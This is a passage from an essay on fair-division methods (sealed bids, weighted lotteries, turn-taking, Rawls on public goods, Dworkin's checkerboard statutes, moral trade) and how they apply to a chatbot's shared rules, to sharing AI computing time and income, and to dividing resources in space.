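Each heir ends up with $10,000 more than a quarter of what he or she thinks the house is worth. The standard is now equal worth as each heir sees it, rather than equal shares of the house. The division is proportional but not envy-free, because Bob and Ted would both rather have Alice's money than their own. She gets more only because she bid more, so the others have a reason to exaggerate their bids. If Bob knew the other bids and bid $199,000, he would leave with about $54,800. But if he misjudged and bid $201,000, he would have to pay about $145,600 for a house that he values at $120,000. According to the summary of *An equilibrium analysis of Knaster's fair division procedure* (2015), bidders who act strategically without knowing one another's valuations do not bid truthfully.

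Carol also needs a lot of cash, and everyone must be willing to take cash instead of the house. LibreTexts' *Discrete Methods Sealed Bids and Markers* includes this in the method's assumptions, saying that no player is emotionally attached to any item and that nobody would go to any length to get the house. But people are often attached to heirlooms such as a grandmother's clock.

The three men could draw straws for the clock, which requires no cash. Each would have a one-third chance of getting it, and because chances can be divided exactly, the draw is sure to meet a standard of equal chances. Who ends up with the clock is then a matter of pure procedural justice, like the result of fair gambling. The chances need not be equal. On John Broome's theory that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, a weighted lottery is the best substitute when only one person can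 have the good. If Ben had looked after the clock for years, so that his claim was twice as strong as either of the others', he would have a one-half chance and they would have a quarter each. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin 2016) discusses Broome's proposal for weighted lotteries and the objections to it.

In Broome's view, however, fairness concerns only how people fare relative to one another. Oddly, this means that if the three men have equal claims, their grandmother's executor would also treat them fairly by withholding the clock from all of them, as *Treating Broome Fairly* points out. Dan's three heaps of parts would be fair too. To explain why the men should draw straws instead, one has to add that it is good for somebody to have the clock, which is not a reason of fairness.

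The men could also take turns keeping the clock for a year each, so that they get equal time instead of equal shares. Going first is a small advantage. If each man values a year with the clock 5 per cent less for every year he has to wait, the first man gets about 35 per cent of the value of each round and the last about 32 per cent. Taking turns works for a clock because it survives being used, but it wouldn't work for a donated kidney.

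| Method | New standard | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation in money | Equal worth, by each person's own valuation | Nobody has the cash, or somebody won't accept it |
| Lottery | Equal chances, or chances in proportion to claims | The losers get nothing |
| Taking turns | Equal time | Use destroys the good, or it matters only at one moment |

### One rule for everyone

Unlike the clock, which one person can take home, the rules an AI model follows are shared. If a chatbot refuses to do something, it refuses for everyone who uses it. Some choices, such as how formal its answers are, affect only the person asking, so a developer can let each user set them. But many rules affect people who don't use the chatbot, and then one rule has to serve everybody.

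Rawls discusses goods of this kind in section 42 of *A Theory of Justice*, separately from the cake example. A public good, he writes, has two features, "indivisibility and publicness". People may want different amounts of it, but everyone who enjoys it must enjoy the same amount. His standard example is national defence, since a country cannot protect its citizens to different degrees according to their wishes. Such goods raise no problem of distribution, but citizens still have to decide how much to provide and who pays. Rawls argues that they must decide this through politics because a market cannot settle it.

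He also explains that when the public is large, one person's contribution to a public good makes no noticeable difference, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. The same applies to choosing an AI's rules. A citizen who spends four weekends discussing them gets the same chatbot as a neighbour who stayed at home, so organisers may have to pay participants or require them to attend, as courts do with jurors.

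An AI's rules are only partly like defence, though. Rawls assumes that all citizens want some defence, even if they disagree about how much. With an AI's rules, one person can see as a wrong what another sees as a benefit, so they may disagree about whether a rule should exist at all.

Whether people can split such a disagreement evenly depends on what they care about. Someone who finds a chatbot's disclaimers tiresome gains a little each time it leaves one out, so removing half of them gives him half of what he wants. But someone who thinks an act is always wrong may gain almost nothing from seeing it half as often.

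### Ten requests

Suppose some people want a chatbot to imitate dead relatives when bereaved users ask it to, while others believe this wrongs the dead. The supporters value each answered request equally, while the objectors care only that the chatbot never does it. Ten such requests are expected.

A developer who wants to treat both groups equally might have the chatbot answer each of ten requests with a probability of one-half. On average it answers five, so the supporters get half of what they want. The objectors get what they want only if it refuses all ten, and the chance of that is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If the developer instead tosses one coin to decide whether the chatbot answers all ten or none, the supporters still get five answers on average, and the objectors have a one-half chance of getting what they want.

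The developer could also try to give the objectors an even chance by answering each request less often. With ten requests, the probability p of answering each one must satisfy (1 − p)¹⁰ = 1/2, so p is about 6.7 per cent, and the supporters can expect fewer than one answer from ten requests. Even with a million requests, if p were recalculated to keep the objectors' chance even, the supporters could expect only about 0.7 answers in total.

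| Policy | Chance that the objectors get what they want | Average number of answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Answer each request with probability 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| Toss one coin for the rule | 50% | 5 |
| Answer each request with probability 6.7% | 50% | 0.67 |

By these figures, the single toss is better for the objectors and no worse for the supporters, but it has drawbacks that the averages don't show. If the chatbot answers half the requests at random, the supporters have about a 98 per cent chance of getting between two and eight answers. With the single toss, they have a one-half chance of getting none. Whichever group loses the toss loses completely, and the developer can give them no reason except that the coin was fair.

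The objectors' even chance also depends on the developer never tossing again. If it repeated the toss every year, the chance of ten years without an imitation would be back to 1 in 1,024. Taking turns is even worse for the objectors, because the chatbot would be sure to imitate the dead in the supporters' first turn. So the objectors need a permanent decision, which would also make it impossible to correct a mistake.

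Answering at random also has a practical flaw, because a refused user can ask again. If each attempt has an even chance of getting an answer, a user who tries up to three times will get one seven times out of eight.

### Why people dislike splitting a moral rule

Random answering also treats two people with the same request differently. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a similar problem with what he called "checkerboard statutes", laws that compromise between rival views of justice. His example is a community evenly divided over abortion that bans it only for women born in odd-numbered years. Westmoreland (1991) sets out and criticises Dworkin's argument in *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism*.

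Dworkin sees two advantages in such a law. It gives each side roughly equal influence over the result, which is what he means by fairness, and each side can expect fewer injustices under it than if its opponents won outright. Yet most people would reject it on principle. Dworkin infers that they care about a further value, which he calls integrity. A state that passes the law lacks integrity because, to justify one part of it, the state must endorse principles that it must reject to justify the rest.

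Westmoreland replies that justice alone explains the rejection of the odd-and-even law. Dworkin's argument assumes that justice means minimizing the number of injustices. But that view would sometimes require a state to convict an innocent person to prevent more injustices elsewhere, and Dworkin does not hold it in the rest of his work. If justice instead forbids the state to use people in certain ways, the law is already unjust, whatever the total number of injustices.

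The chatbot example gives each of them some support. Objectors who count wrongs would rather have five imitations than ten, so answering half the requests gives them half of what they want. Objectors who want the practice never to happen do not count this way. Whether a prohibition can be divided therefore depends partly on the moral view of the people who want it. Dworkin's complaint also applies to the developer, whose chatbot would refuse one widow out of respect for the dead and then imitate another widow's husband.

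A single coin toss avoids that inconsistency because it treats all users alike, but the developer would still be following a moral rule it had picked by chance. The developer could instead draw the line for a reason, for example by having the chatbot imitate only people who agreed to it in writing before they died. That would fully satisfy objectors who were worried about consent, but it would give almost nothing to those who think imitation is wrong in itself.

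### Trading one rule for another

Several indivisible things can be easier to share than one, as Dan's four objects were, and the same is true of rules. Suppose the two groups also disagree about whether the chatbot should give seriously ill users a blunt estimate of how long they have to live. Out of 100 points, the objectors put 80 on the rule about the dead and 20 on the rule about illness, while the supporters put 30 on the dead and 70 on illness. If each group gets its way on the rule it cares about more, the objectors get 80 points and the supporters 70. Tossing a coin for each rule would give each group 50 on average.

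In a part of *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays on how to improve the long-run future, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call exchanges of this kind moral trade. In one of their examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it.

Such trades work only when people care about different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that two people who both think worship matters most, but who worship different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. If the objectors and the supporters both put 80 points on the rule about the dead, one side can get only 20.

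Trade also gives people a reason to make threats. If Alice doesn't care about animals and Bob does, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her something. Similarly, in talks about a chatbot's rules, a group could demand a rule it doesn't want to get something in return for dropping it. Paying the objectors would raise the same difficulty as it did with the clock.

### What AI creates that people can divide

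AI also produces things that are much more like cake than its rules are. A chip working on Ann's request cannot work on Joe's at the same moment, and computing time can be divided into portions as small as anyone likes. The income from AI is money, which is easy to divide. The choose-last rule can even work for computing time. If two people share a computer, one can split the week's hours into two schedules and let the other pick first.

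In a 2024 interview, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, raised the idea of a "universal basic compute", under which everyone would get a share of a future model's computing capacity to use, sell or give away. If eight billion people shared a million chips equally, each person would get about 11 seconds a day on one chip, so most people would probably pool their time or sell it.

If people can sell their computing time, the shares are equal only at first, though a supporter can reply that the sellers chose the money. The hungry man's objection to equal slices also applies, because a patient whose doctors need a long computation has more use for the time than someone who wants help with a quiz. And every share comes with the same model, whose rules nobody can divide. People who want to talk to an imitation of a dead parent gain nothing from extra computing time if the model refuses to provide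 one.

Sharing the income equally raises a different problem. A company that earns £1 billion could pay £20 to each of 50 million adults, but its engineers and investors can say, like the man who baked the cake, that they made what is being shared. Rawls would settle their claims by the public rules under which they worked. Someone who favours an equal dividend could respond that the company's models learn from the writing of a vast number of people, who therefore also helped to produce the income. That may justify paying the writers something, but it does not show that everyone should get the same.

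No one made the stars, so in that respect proposals for dividing resources in space fit Rawls's cake example better. MacAskill expects that advanced AI could make space settlement possible, and notes that almost all the resources anyone could ever use lie outside the solar system. He asks whether people should divide them equally. If no one decides, he thinks it reasonably likely that whichever country or company arrives first will keep what it takes. He calls this "seizers keepers" and considers it very unlikely to be the best arrangement.

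MacAskill lists several open questions about equal division and says he has no good answers to them. One is who should get a share. If only people now alive get shares, later generations depend on the generosity of the first owners. If digital people also get shares, their numbers matter, because he expects them to reproduce much faster than humans. If there were 80 billion of them and eight billion humans, an equal division would leave the humans with about 9 per cent, and anyone who could copy himself could increase his side's share.

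An equal share also means little to someone who doesn't want a distant star system. Trade could help. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a large group that wants a pleasant society much like ours and a smaller one that wants as much happiness as possible. If the large group takes the Milky Way and the smaller one takes every other galaxy within reach, both get nearly everything they want. An informed divider can make the same sort of gain with a cake that is half chocolate and half vanilla.

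But the arrangement works only if each group is content to leave the other alone. MacAskill asks whether owners should be free to create beings that suffer terribly. Someone who thinks creating them is wrong anywhere is in the same position as the objectors to the chatbot, and giving him a galaxy of his own doesn't help. Threats could also spoil the arrangement. Suppose people spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats, and the harm this does counts a hundred times as much as an equal amount of good. Even if everyone used the other 99 per cent perfectly, the harm would slightly outweigh the good.

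Equal shares still have one practical advantage: the rule is simple. Countries that expect to fight over space, or to race one another to build the strongest AI, might find it easier to agree on one share for each person than on any list of special claims. A country sure of its people's share would also have less to fear from losing the race. But it would have to trust the winner to honour the agreement, and the division itself would not make the winner do so.

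### Which procedures need a divisible good?

A procedure for choosing values needs a divisible good only if it works by handing out separate shares, as the choose-last rule, the last-diminisher procedure, turn-taking and the chatbot that answers half the requests all do. A vote, a discussion that ends in agreement, or a single coin toss selects one rule for everybody. A vote can still divide influence equally, and a toss can divide chances equally, but the rule itself need not be divisible.

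The last-diminisher procedure guarantees each participant a share, but a vote on a rule that is either in force or not cannot guarantee each of three voters a third of what he wants. A group that is always in the minority may lose every time. Trades across several rules can reduce this problem, as can limits that everyone agrees on before the vote. If the vote is about a chatbot that imitates the dead, sharing its income equally would give the losers money, but those who objected to the imitation would not count that as a partial victory.
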